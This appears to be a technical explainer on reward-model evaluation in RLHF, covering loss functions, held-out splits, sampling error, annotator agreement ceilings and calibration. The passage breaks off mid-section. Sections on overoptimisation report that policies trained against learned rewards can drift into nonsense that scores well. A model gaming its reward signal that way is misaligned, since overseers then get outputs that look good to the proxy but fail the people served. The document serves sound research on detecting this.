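# Using held-out accuracy to decide when to retrain a reward model in RLHF

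## How reward models are trained and where the decision to retrain arises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give responses that people prefer. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two answers. Developers gather many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for the kind of response that people preferred. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. At this stage the language model is called the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Paul Christiano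 and colleagues with popularising the standard form of RLHF in 2017. In those early experiments, people compared stretches of Atari play, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book.

A reward model is trained to imitate human judgement, but it can do so poorly. To check, teams set aside some of the human comparisons between responses before training, then measure the held-out accuracy, which is how often the trained model scores the preferred response higher. This takes very little computing time, but decisions based on the result, such as whether to retrain the model, can involve a good deal of money and computing time.

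### One turn of the loop

The RLHF loop starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. The two responses and the label form a preference pair. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the book. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first response.

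Once developers have enough pairs, they train the reward model. They usually copy the instruction-following model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. During policy optimisation, the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Someone then has to judge the new policy's responses. If the work continues, developers sample new pairs from the improved policy, have annotators label them, and repeat the process.

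According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT, whose approach later models followed, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Meta documented five RLHF steps for Llama 2, and leading models now go through many rounds.

Reward models are retrained because they tend to be inaccurate on responses unlike the ones they were trained on, and training moves the policy toward exactly those responses. How often to collect new labels is a judgement call. According to Casper and colleagues, collecting them too often wastes some of the information in the existing labels, while collecting them too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model's scores mean little.

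### The loss on a single pair

The usual training loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ is $i$'s strength divided by the sum of the two. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, with $r$ free to be any number, the chance becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the pairs, the average of

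$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the vague answer about the sky a score of 0.5. The table shows what happens for five different scores of the Rayleigh answer, which the annotator preferred.

| Rayleigh score | Gap | Modelled chance of the annotator's choice | Loss | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | right |
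| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | right |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | right |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | wrong |
| −2.5 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | wrong |

Accuracy uses only the last column. Over $N$ held-out pairs it is

$$\text{held-out accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(\text{preferred}_i) > r(\text{rejected}_i)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Coin-flipping scores 50%. The top three rows of the table all earn the same full mark, although the losses differ by a factor of about thirteen, and the step from the third row to the fourth flips the mark while the loss barely moves.

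Accuracy and average loss can rank reward models in opposite orders. On ten held-out pairs, one reward model might get nine right with a score gap of 1 each and one wrong by 3, for an accuracy of 90% and an average loss of 0.59. Another might get eight right with a gap of 1 each and two wrong by 0.1 each, for an accuracy of 80% and an average loss of 0.40. Which model is better depends on what the scores are for and how far anyone can trust a difference of one pair in ten.

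The loss can also contribute to overfitting. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a force of $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3, and 0.95 when the order is wrong by 3. The push continues even once the order is right, and it is strongest for pairs the model gets badly wrong, which will include pairs that the annotator mislabelled. Both the RLHF Book and the lecture describe training reward models for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, as common practice, and the risk of overfitting is presumably part of the reason.

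The loss and the accuracy depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes neither, so a reward of 4 means nothing in isolation. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but it changes the loss and, as the next step shows, can change the policy a great deal.

### Two ways to optimise against the scores

In policy-gradient training, the policy samples responses, the reward model scores each complete response, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the classic algorithm of this type. Left to itself the process can go badly wrong; Casper and colleagues cite cases in which language models trained without any restraint learned to produce nonsense that scored well. The usual restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved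 from its starting point. For one prompt it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of giving response $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's. The value is zero if nothing has changed. Training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, and a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to where it began.

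In the ideal case, the best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose both sky answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$. With a gap of 0.1, the optimised policy favours the Rayleigh answer by 1.1 to 1, and with a gap of 3, by 20 to 1. Held-out accuracy on this pair is the same for both reward models. Multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal solution, but the size of the gaps still affects them.

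Best-of-n sampling is much simpler. Developers draw $n$ responses from the starting model, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the model. If they then fine-tune the model on the selected responses, Lambert calls the procedure rejection sampling, though other writers use the two names interchangeably. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the use of a reward model closest to what accuracy measures.

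It too moves the distribution of outputs, and the literature has a standard formula for how far:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

A response's position $u$ in the ranking of all possible responses by reward runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Picking the best of $n$ draws multiplies the probability at position $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the original distribution is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the winners. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over the winners, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. It stays modest even when $n$ is very large, at 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for $n=4$, 1.8 for $n=16$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$.

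Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which papers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, however large $n$ gets, while the formula grows without limit and already gives 1.40 at $n=10$. The formula is close when the $n$ draws are unlikely to include repeats, which should be true of long free-form answers but not of yes-or-no questions.

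KL figures also don't compare well between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same amount of optimisation. In their runs, a KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to hyperparameters.

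### Learned rewards beside verifiers and rubrics

As of 2026, a learned reward model is one of several sources of reward. Where a program can check the answer, as with unit tests for code, developers use its result as the reward. These verifiers give clear pass-or-fail results, but they need problems with checkable answers, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt, and have a language model score a response on each criterion. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as "increasingly becoming the default recipe" for such tasks. It is harder to tell how far that holds inside the large laboratories, because developers often document their practice only in part, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement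 Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes.

The available technical reports describe mixtures of reward sources. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based rewards with two types of reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses checkers where possible and a generative reward model for everything else. This is a language model that produces the judgement, trained on preference pairs with much the same log-sigmoid loss as above. Rubrics also need validation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the rubric score as a proxy objective and compares candidate graders with the majority vote of a reference panel on 2,000 medical and science prompts, which is similar to a held-out accuracy test.

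### What teams decide with the figure

The most immediate use of held-out accuracy is to decide whether a reward model is good enough to use in policy training. An alternative is to optimise a policy against the reward model and have people judge the results. Casper and colleagues call this expensive and noisy, and the results depend on the algorithm and its settings as well as on the reward model. Scoring a few thousand held-out pairs requires no policy training.

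Teams also use held-out accuracy to decide whether to retrain. A team may have a new base model, a different learning rate to try, or an old reward model whose accuracy has dropped on recent preference pairs. In each case, it compares accuracy before and after retraining. The third decision is whether to pay for more preference data or for better labels on existing data. The RLHF Book mentions data budgets on the order of $100,000 to $1 million, which most groups working in the open can't afford, so a one-point change in accuracy that sampling error could explain isn't enough reason to spend the money.

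Accuracy is an appealing guide to all of these because it's a single number that is available quickly. However, Liu and colleagues, in a survey of reward models for reasoning, warn that it may not match how a reward model performs in use. Even when the number is trustworthy, a low value doesn't show whether the training procedure or the data is at fault, and a high value can still leave problems undetected.

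### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A trained policy that turns out worse than its reward scores indicated may have either of two different causes, and the literature sometimes uses the same name for both. The RLHF Book, in its short history of the field, describes overoptimisation as the ability of RL optimisers to "over-fit" to reward models, and Casper and colleagues discuss the same problem as "overfitting by the policy".

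Reward model overfitting happens while the reward model is being trained, before it is used to train a policy. The model fits its training pairs too closely, including mislabelled pairs and accidental patterns. For example, if the preferred answers in the training pairs happened to contain more bullet points, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers with bullet points. Its accuracy then falls on new pairs that lack this pattern, and a held-out set is meant to detect that drop.

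Overoptimisation happens later, when the policy is trained against the reward model. Gao and colleagues use the word for optimising against a learned score until the true objective suffers. They call the learned score the proxy reward and the trusted one the gold reward. Past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Held-out accuracy can't detect this because, in the usual setup, the reward model's parameters and the held-out pairs stay fixed throughout policy training. Recomputing the accuracy at the end of the run would give the same number as at the start, even though the responses that the reward model has to score have changed.

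Overoptimisation can also occur without an overfitted reward model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a large reward model replaced the human annotators and labelled every pair deterministically from its own scores. This removed annotator noise, though perhaps not every accidental pattern, and overoptimisation still appeared. More generally, overoptimisation can be expected because many different reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons, even if the set is unlimited and correctly labelled, and these functions can disagree about responses that the comparisons don't cover.

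Confusing overfitting with distribution shift can lead a team to choose the wrong remedy. Making fewer passes over the data, or adding more pairs from the same source, may well fix an overfitted reward model. These changes help much less when the policy has moved to responses unlike any in those pairs. In that case, the team can stop the optimisation sooner or label some of the new responses. Casper and colleagues observe that without such labels, the team will have trouble even noticing the problem during training.

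## Building a held-out preference set and reading its accuracy

The choice of held-out pairs matters because a reward model can score well on pairs whose answers appeared in its training data in another form. Even with a sound set, the measured accuracy depends on the number of pairs, the reliability of the labels and how close in quality the two responses in each pair are.

### Splitting by prompt

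The obvious method, shuffling all the pairs and holding back a few per cent, can overstate accuracy on new prompts when several pairs share a prompt. In MultiPref, a public dataset used in some of the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025), 10,461 pairs share 5,323 prompts, so a random split would leave many prompts in both the training and held-out sets. Suppose three responses A, B and C answer one prompt, and the training set contains the pairs A over B and B over C. A reward model that has merely memorised those two pairs scores A above B and B above C, so it will also get the held-out pair A over C right.

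Splitting a conversation between the training and test sets also leaks information about the test set. For the dataset in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), workers chose between two replies at each turn of a chat and continued from the chosen one. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons, and the context for the second comparison includes the winning reply from the first. If the second comparison is in the training set and the first is in the test set, the reward model has been trained on text containing the winning reply but not the losing one. All comparisons from a conversation should therefore go in the same set.

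The team can split the prompts with a hash, a fixed function that turns a text into an effectively random number. A prompt goes into the held-out set if its number falls in, say, the lowest 5% of the range, so the same prompt always lands on the same side of the split, even if it reappears in data from six months later. A shuffle with a fixed random seed doesn't ensure this, because adding rows changes the order. For conversations, the team can hash the opening message.

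A leak between training and test data can push held-out accuracy up or down, as Jan Kirin's corrections to his own paper show. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of a frozen language model to predict which of two replies people had preferred. The first version of the paper made two rows from each pair, one the exact negative of the other, and split the data by row, so the test set contained mirror images of training rows. The probe scored 84.5%. It scores 61.5% in the corrected version, which splits by pair and also changes how it truncates long conversations. A second probe, which labelled replies one at a time, had scored 21.75%, far below chance, because 74% of the test replies had their partner, with the opposite label, in the training set. Mirror-image rows are an extreme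 case, and an ordinary overlap of prompts would probably distort accuracy less. Kirin checks for leaks by counting the units that appear on both sides of the split, which should be zero.

Some recent papers split their data by prompt. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines its splits by prompt or question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits by query, 8:1:1, and balances topics so that each one appears in every part.

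### New batches, near-duplicates and a final set

Preference data usually arrives in batches, and later batches contain responses from newer policies. A test set drawn only from the first batch would measure the reward model on responses the current policy no longer produces. Holding out part of every batch and recording which batch each pair came from addresses this problem.

Exact matching of prompts misses paraphrases and lightly edited copies, so teams commonly search for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several public datasets whose training prompts overlapped with test questions, all found by matching runs of eight words. The technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough procedure. To keep benchmark questions out of the training data, the developers looked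 for shared runs of 8 and 13 words and for similar embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning. They then used a language model to rate the texts that overlapped enough, and removed those rated as serious contamination. The same steps would work for a team's own held-out prompts.

Overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate the score, so it is better to test for an effect than to guess. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,000 of its training prompts might overlap with RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Removing the affected pairs and retraining with the same settings raised the scores. The audit in *Maya a1* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses between options, finds the most similar training row for each test item by comparing sequences of five characters. Accuracy on the items with low similarity equalled overall accuracy,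 so memorising similar training rows was probably not raising the score.

Tuning also makes a held-out set less reliable, because each time a team reads the accuracy and then changes the learning rate or the data mix, the set becomes a little less independent of the model. If a team trains 20 equally good reward models and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the winner's figure will be about 2 to 3 points too high on average, depending on how similar the models' mistakes are. Teams therefore need a development set for tuning and a final set that nobody scores until the choices are final. Choosing the decision rule beforehand also helps. *Maya a1* set a significance level of 1% and a minimum effect of 5 points before computing the results of its fix.

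Scoring details can change held-out accuracy by several points. Kirin found that 649 of 8,000 held-out pairs had become identical inputs, nearly all because the software cut off the end of long conversations, where the two replies differ. The probe gave both inputs in each of these pairs the same score, so the rule "correct if the preferred reply scores higher" counted every one as an error. Giving half credit for exact ties raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. Order also matters for a judge that reads both replies together, as some generative reward models do. One of Kirin's evaluators scored 94.9% when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% when it always came second. Averaging the evaluator's scores for each pair over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

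### Llama 2's test sets

*Llama 2*, Meta's report on its 2023 chat models (Touvron, Martin, et al., 2023), is still an unusually full public account of such a test. Annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different model variants, and chose one. They also marked the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and held out 1,000 examples from each batch to form the test sets. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

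The final helpfulness model scored 63.2% on its own test set, the best result that Touvron and colleagues reported on those pairs. GPT-4, when prompted to pick the better answer, scored 58.6%, and two publicly available reward models scored below 54%. The helpfulness model scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, 75.5% on OpenAI's summarisation data and 80.0% on Stanford's SHP dataset of forum posts. Percentages from different test sets can't be compared, and there is no general pass mark.

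### Sampling error and the size of the set

A held-out set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different accuracy. If the pairs are independent and the measured accuracy is $p$, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}},$$

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. With 1,000 pairs at 63%, the standard error is 1.5 points and the interval is plus or minus 3 points. With 100 pairs it is plus or minus 9.5, and with 10,000 it is plus or minus 0.9. Cutting the interval in half takes four times as many pairs.

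The formula gives too narrow an interval when several pairs share a prompt, since a reward model that misjudges one of them is more likely to misjudge the others. With $m$ pairs per prompt and a correlation $c$ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)c$. For 1,000 pairs on 250 prompts with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6 and the interval widens from 3 points to 3.8. A bootstrap, which recomputes the accuracy on many random resamples of the data, accounts for this correlation if it resamples whole prompts. For small groups or accuracies close to 100%, the Wilson interval is safer than the simple formula. Both *Maya a1* and *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) use it.

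Comparing two reward models takes more data than measuring one, because both figures are uncertain. Suppose a team wants to tell an accuracy of 70% from one of 65%, with a separate test set for each model. The usual standard is a 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. The number of pairs in each set is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.70\times 0.30 + 0.65\times 0.35\big]}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}400.$$

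Distinguishing 67% accuracy from 65% takes about 8,800 pairs per model when the two models are scored on different pairs. A team with 1,000 held-out pairs therefore has very little evidence of a real improvement if its new model scores two points above an old figure from different pairs.

### Testing two reward models on the same pairs

It is much cheaper to score both reward models on the same pairs. Most pairs will then be uninformative, because both models get them right or both get them wrong. McNemar's test uses only the rest. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that only the new model gets right and $c$ the number that only the old one gets right. If the models are equally good, $b$ and $c$ should differ only by chance. The version with a continuity correction in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* computes

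$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c},$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

Suppose the old model gets 650 of 1,000 pairs right and the new one gets 680, with $b = 115$ pairs that only the new model gets right and $c = 85$ that only the old one does. McNemar's statistic, with continuity correction, is $29^2/200 = 4.2$, so the three-point gain is significant at the 5% level. If the same two accuracies had come from separate sets of 1,000 pairs, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

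The saving depends on how often the two models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) approximates the variance of the difference in accuracy as the share of discordant pairs, $(b+c)/n$, divided by $n$. The table uses this formula, again with 80% power.

| Share of pairs on which only one model is right | Smallest gain detectable with 1,000 pairs | Pairs needed for a 5-point gain |
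|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 points | 310 |
| 20% | 4.0 points | 630 |
| 30% | 4.9 points | 940 |
| 44% | 5.9 points | 1,380 |

The last row is what we would expect from two models with accuracies of 65% and 70% whose mistakes are unrelated. Even then, a shared set halves the labelling, since 1,380 pairs replace two separate sets of that size. Two reward models that share a base model and most of their training data should disagree much less often. For 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the formula for separate samples. The 20% row gives almost the same saving, but each team has to measure how often its own reward models disagree.

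A statistical test can't establish a difference of only a few pairs. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, the two best methods for one model scored 64.81% and 65.68% on a held-out tenth of the data, or roughly 570 pairs, so they differed by about five pairs. Even if the higher-scoring method got those five right, the other got them wrong, and their results matched on every other pair, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06.

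### The agreement ceiling

More pairs shrink the sampling error, but they don't make the labels any more reliable. Annotators make mistakes, and a reward model that disagrees with a mistaken label loses a mark for being right. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, the label matches it with probability $a$, and the reward model matches it with probability $q$, independently of the label. The model agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong, so the observed accuracy is

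$$p = qa + (1-q)(1-a).$$

A perfect reward model has $q = 1$ and so scores $a$, which is the agreement ceiling. Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{p-(1-a)}{2a-1}.$$

With $a = 0.75$, an observed 65% means the model is right on 80% of the pairs. The correction also magnifies sampling error. At this value of $a$ it doubles the error, so an observed 65% plus or minus 3 points becomes a $q$ of 80% plus or minus 6 points.

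Nobody can observe $a$ directly. Teams can measure the rate $g$ at which two annotators agree about the same pair, but this isn't the ceiling. If both annotators are right with probability $a$, independently, they agree with probability

$$g = a^2 + (1-a)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2g-1}\right).$$

If each annotator's labels are correct with probability $a = 0.75$, two annotators agree only 62.5% of the time, because either one's mistake can cause a disagreement.

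Treating every pair as equally error-prone is unrealistic, though, and the ceiling can be as low as $g$ itself. Take an agreement rate of 71.4%. It could come from labels that are right 83% of the time on every pair. It could also come from a dataset in which 42.8% of the pairs are so clear that everyone agrees and the rest are pure toss-ups, since half of the remaining 57.2% would agree by luck. In that dataset no reward model can expect to beat 71.4%, because nothing predicts the label of a toss-up. To cover the cases in between, let annotators choose the more popular response in a pair with probability $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is 0 for a toss-up and 1 for unanimity. The agreement rate is then $(1+\overline{d^2})/2$ and the ceiling is $(1+\bar d)/2$, where the bars denote averages over the pairs. As $\bar d$ always lies between $\overline{d^2}$ and its square root,

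$$g \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2g-1}\right).$$

Recent measurements of $g$ are mostly between 60% and 80%. Lv and colleagues had three experts, from a pool of 16, compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people redid some of their own comparisons after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 cases. Where they had first called a response only slightly better, they made the same choice in 17 of 29 cases (95% interval 41% to 74%). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) collects older figures, including 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. The ceilings in the table are for single labels.

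| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | 63–75% |
| Wang and colleagues, citing OpenAI | Labellers with each other | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | about 80% | 80–89% |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts with each other | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | People with themselves | 68.0% | 68–80% |

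The first row is less certain than the rest because researchers and crowdworkers may want different things and the comparison used only about 320 examples.

The width of these ranges affects the conclusions. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound and conclude that their best method, at 65.68%, has closed most of the gap. But their test labels are majority votes of three experts. If every expert is right 83% of the time on every pair, the majority is right 92% of the time, and 65.68% corresponds to a true accuracy of only 69%. Their conclusion holds only if most of the disagreement comes from toss-ups. That may well be true, because they deliberately kept only the two best reports for each query, but an average agreement rate can't show whether it is. A team could check by collecting many labels for each of a few hundred pairs and seeing whether the votes cluster near an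 even split.

The other doubtful assumption is that the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. If annotators tend to favour long answers, a reward model trained on their choices will too, and both will make the same mistakes. This raises the observed accuracy by twice the covariance between the model being right and the label being right. With $a = 0.75$ and a covariance of 0.05, an observed 65% corresponds to a true accuracy of 60%, rather than the 80% calculated by assuming independence. Hard pairs that both people and models tend to get wrong have the same effect. The corrected figure is therefore usually too high.

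There is good evidence that label errors are spread very unevenly across preference pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Wang and colleagues ranked validation pairs by how strongly ten reward models favoured the response labelled as better, and had GPT-4 label the same pairs. The original labels matched GPT-4's on 95.6% of the 500 most strongly favoured pairs, 54.4% of pairs where the reward models had no clear preference, and only 16.4% of the 500 least favoured. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, but these differences are large.

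Estimates of label noise need to be checked against the accuracy that reward models have achieved. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that almost 48% of the labels in SHP are wrong, which would put the ceiling on accuracy at about 52%. Llama 2's helpfulness model scored 80.0% on a smaller selection from the same source. Either the noise estimate is far too high for those pairs, or many of the "wrong" labels follow a pattern that a reward model can learn.

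### How the mix of pairs changes the average

Llama 2's preference labels have four levels of strength, so the average accuracy of 63.2% can be broken down by level. The helpfulness model's accuracy fell steadily from the clearest preferences to the faintest. The last three columns give the share of each level in three hypothetical test sets.

| Annotator's rating | Accuracy | Equal shares | Mostly faint | Mostly clear |
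|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Better | 67.5% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Average accuracy | | 66.0% | 61.7% | 70.2% |

The average moves by more than eight points without any change to the model. The same effect can hide a real improvement. If a new reward model is two points better at every level, but the team tests it on the mostly faint set and the old one on equal shares, the new model will appear about two points worse. Newer test sets can easily become mostly faint as the policy improves, since two good responses are often harder to tell apart.

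How a team treats ties also changes the mix. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons at the weakest available preference strength. In the MultiPref experiments, the researchers excluded ties, which made up 26% of the annotations, from both training and testing. Dropping the bottom row from the mostly faint set would raise its average from 61.7% to 66.4%. Such exclusions may explain part of the gap between the Llama 2 helpfulness model's 72.0% on Anthropic's data and its 63.2% on Meta's own.

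Pairs with faint preferences also do little to separate good reward models from bad ones. On helpfulness pairs, Meta's safety model was 16 points less accurate than its helpfulness model where preferences were clearest, but only 2.5 points less accurate where they were faintest. Touvron and colleagues believed that accuracy on distinct responses mattered most for improving the chat model, though whether it best predicts the quality of the trained policy is a separate empirical question.

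A team should report accuracy for each level of preference strength and use fixed weights to calculate the overall figure. The weights should reflect the comparisons that the reward model will have to make, and they should stay the same when the test set grows. It is also useful to group results by topic, batch and response length. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was somewhat higher at the start of a conversation and nearly constant afterwards. They also found that accuracy fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses had high scores, which a team will want to know before training a policy to write high-scoring responses.

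To get an interval of about 3 points for each of the four groups, a team needs roughly 1,000 pairs per group, which would mean 10,000 pairs altogether in the mostly faint set. It can use fewer pairs by oversampling the rare groups and then applying the fixed weights. A small sample can also suggest a pattern that doesn't hold in the full data. In 500 pairs, Kirin originally found that the rejected replies were longer on average, but on the full test split of 8,552 pairs, the longer reply was preferred 52.9% of the time.

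### Calibration

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two responses' scores. Calibration measures whether these gaps match how often annotators agree with the model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 implies a 73% chance that annotators choose the higher-scoring response, so if the reward model is well calibrated, they choose it in about 73% of such pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that the true preference probabilities are unknown, so in practice one compares the predictions with observed frequencies.

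To do this, a team turns each gap into the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins and sorts the pairs into bins, often ten. Within each bin it compares the average prediction, $\mathrm{conf}_k$, with the measured accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_k$. The expected calibration error is the average difference over the bins, weighted by the number of pairs $N_k$ in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{N_k}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\big|.$$

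*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applies a binned error of this kind to reward models on an RLHF benchmark. If a model has a score gap of 1 on every pair and is right 73% of the time, its calibration error is zero. Multiplying all its scores by three leaves accuracy at 73% but raises the predicted probability to 95% and the calibration error to 22 points.

Accuracy and calibration often improve together. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a baseline language model scored 69.56% on RewardBench with a calibration error of 26.72%, while the paper's best reward model scored 90.90% with an error of 5.18%. But the example with the tripled scores shows that they don't always improve together, so a team has to measure both.

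A reward model should be calibrated to the noisy label, not the unobserved correct answer. If labels are right 75% of the time on every pair, even a perfect reward model should never be more than 75% confident about what the annotator chose, which limits the reward gap to $\log 3$, or about 1.1. Gaps of 3 on such data would indicate overconfidence. On real data, where some preferences are nearly unanimous, larger gaps can be justified for the clear pairs.

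Measuring calibration takes more test data than measuring accuracy, because each bin contains only part of the set. With 1,000 pairs in ten equal bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model a measured calibration error of roughly 3 or 4 points. Bai and colleagues normally held out 5% of their data, but used a 65/35 split to measure calibration more precisely. They plotted accuracy against score gap and compared the curve with the logistic function. The curve for a model trained only on helpfulness data followed the function closely, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident.

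If the scores are uniformly too spread out or too compressed, dividing them all by one constant fitted on the development set corrects much of the error without changing accuracy. The KL coefficient $\beta$ then needs to be set for the rescaled scores. A good calibration curve applies only to the kind of responses and the range of scores in the test set. Bai and colleagues stated this limit on their own result, and they found significant failures when reinforcement learning pushed the policy towards much higher scores.

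## Spotting overfitting while the reward model trains

A team can evaluate the reward model on the development set every 50 or 100 steps during training and plot held-out accuracy and loss next to accuracy and loss on the training pairs. The curves show when overfitting begins, which a single evaluation at the end can't.

### Reading the curves

During the first epoch, the training loss is close to a held-out measurement, because the software normally computes the loss on each batch before updating the model on it. This stops being true in the second epoch, because the model has already seen every pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (*What do Reward Models Memorize?*, 2026) trained reward models on two public preference datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. The training loss dropped sharply at the end of each epoch, which they take as a sign of memorisation. Held-out accuracy was highest after one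 epoch, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and had fallen to 63% and 69% after three.

A gap between training and held-out accuracy doesn't prove harm, since a model can memorise some pairs and still get better at judging new ones. The warning sign is a held-out curve that starts to get worse, and held-out loss can rise while accuracy stays flat. Suppose a reward model gets the same seven of ten held-out pairs right at every checkpoint, and the two responses' scores differ by the same amount in all ten pairs. Under the standard pairwise log loss, once that difference passes about 0.85, increasing it further raises the average loss, because the loss grows more on the three wrong pairs than it falls on the seven right ones.

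| Size of the gap | Loss on each right pair | Loss on each wrong pair | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.73 | 70% |
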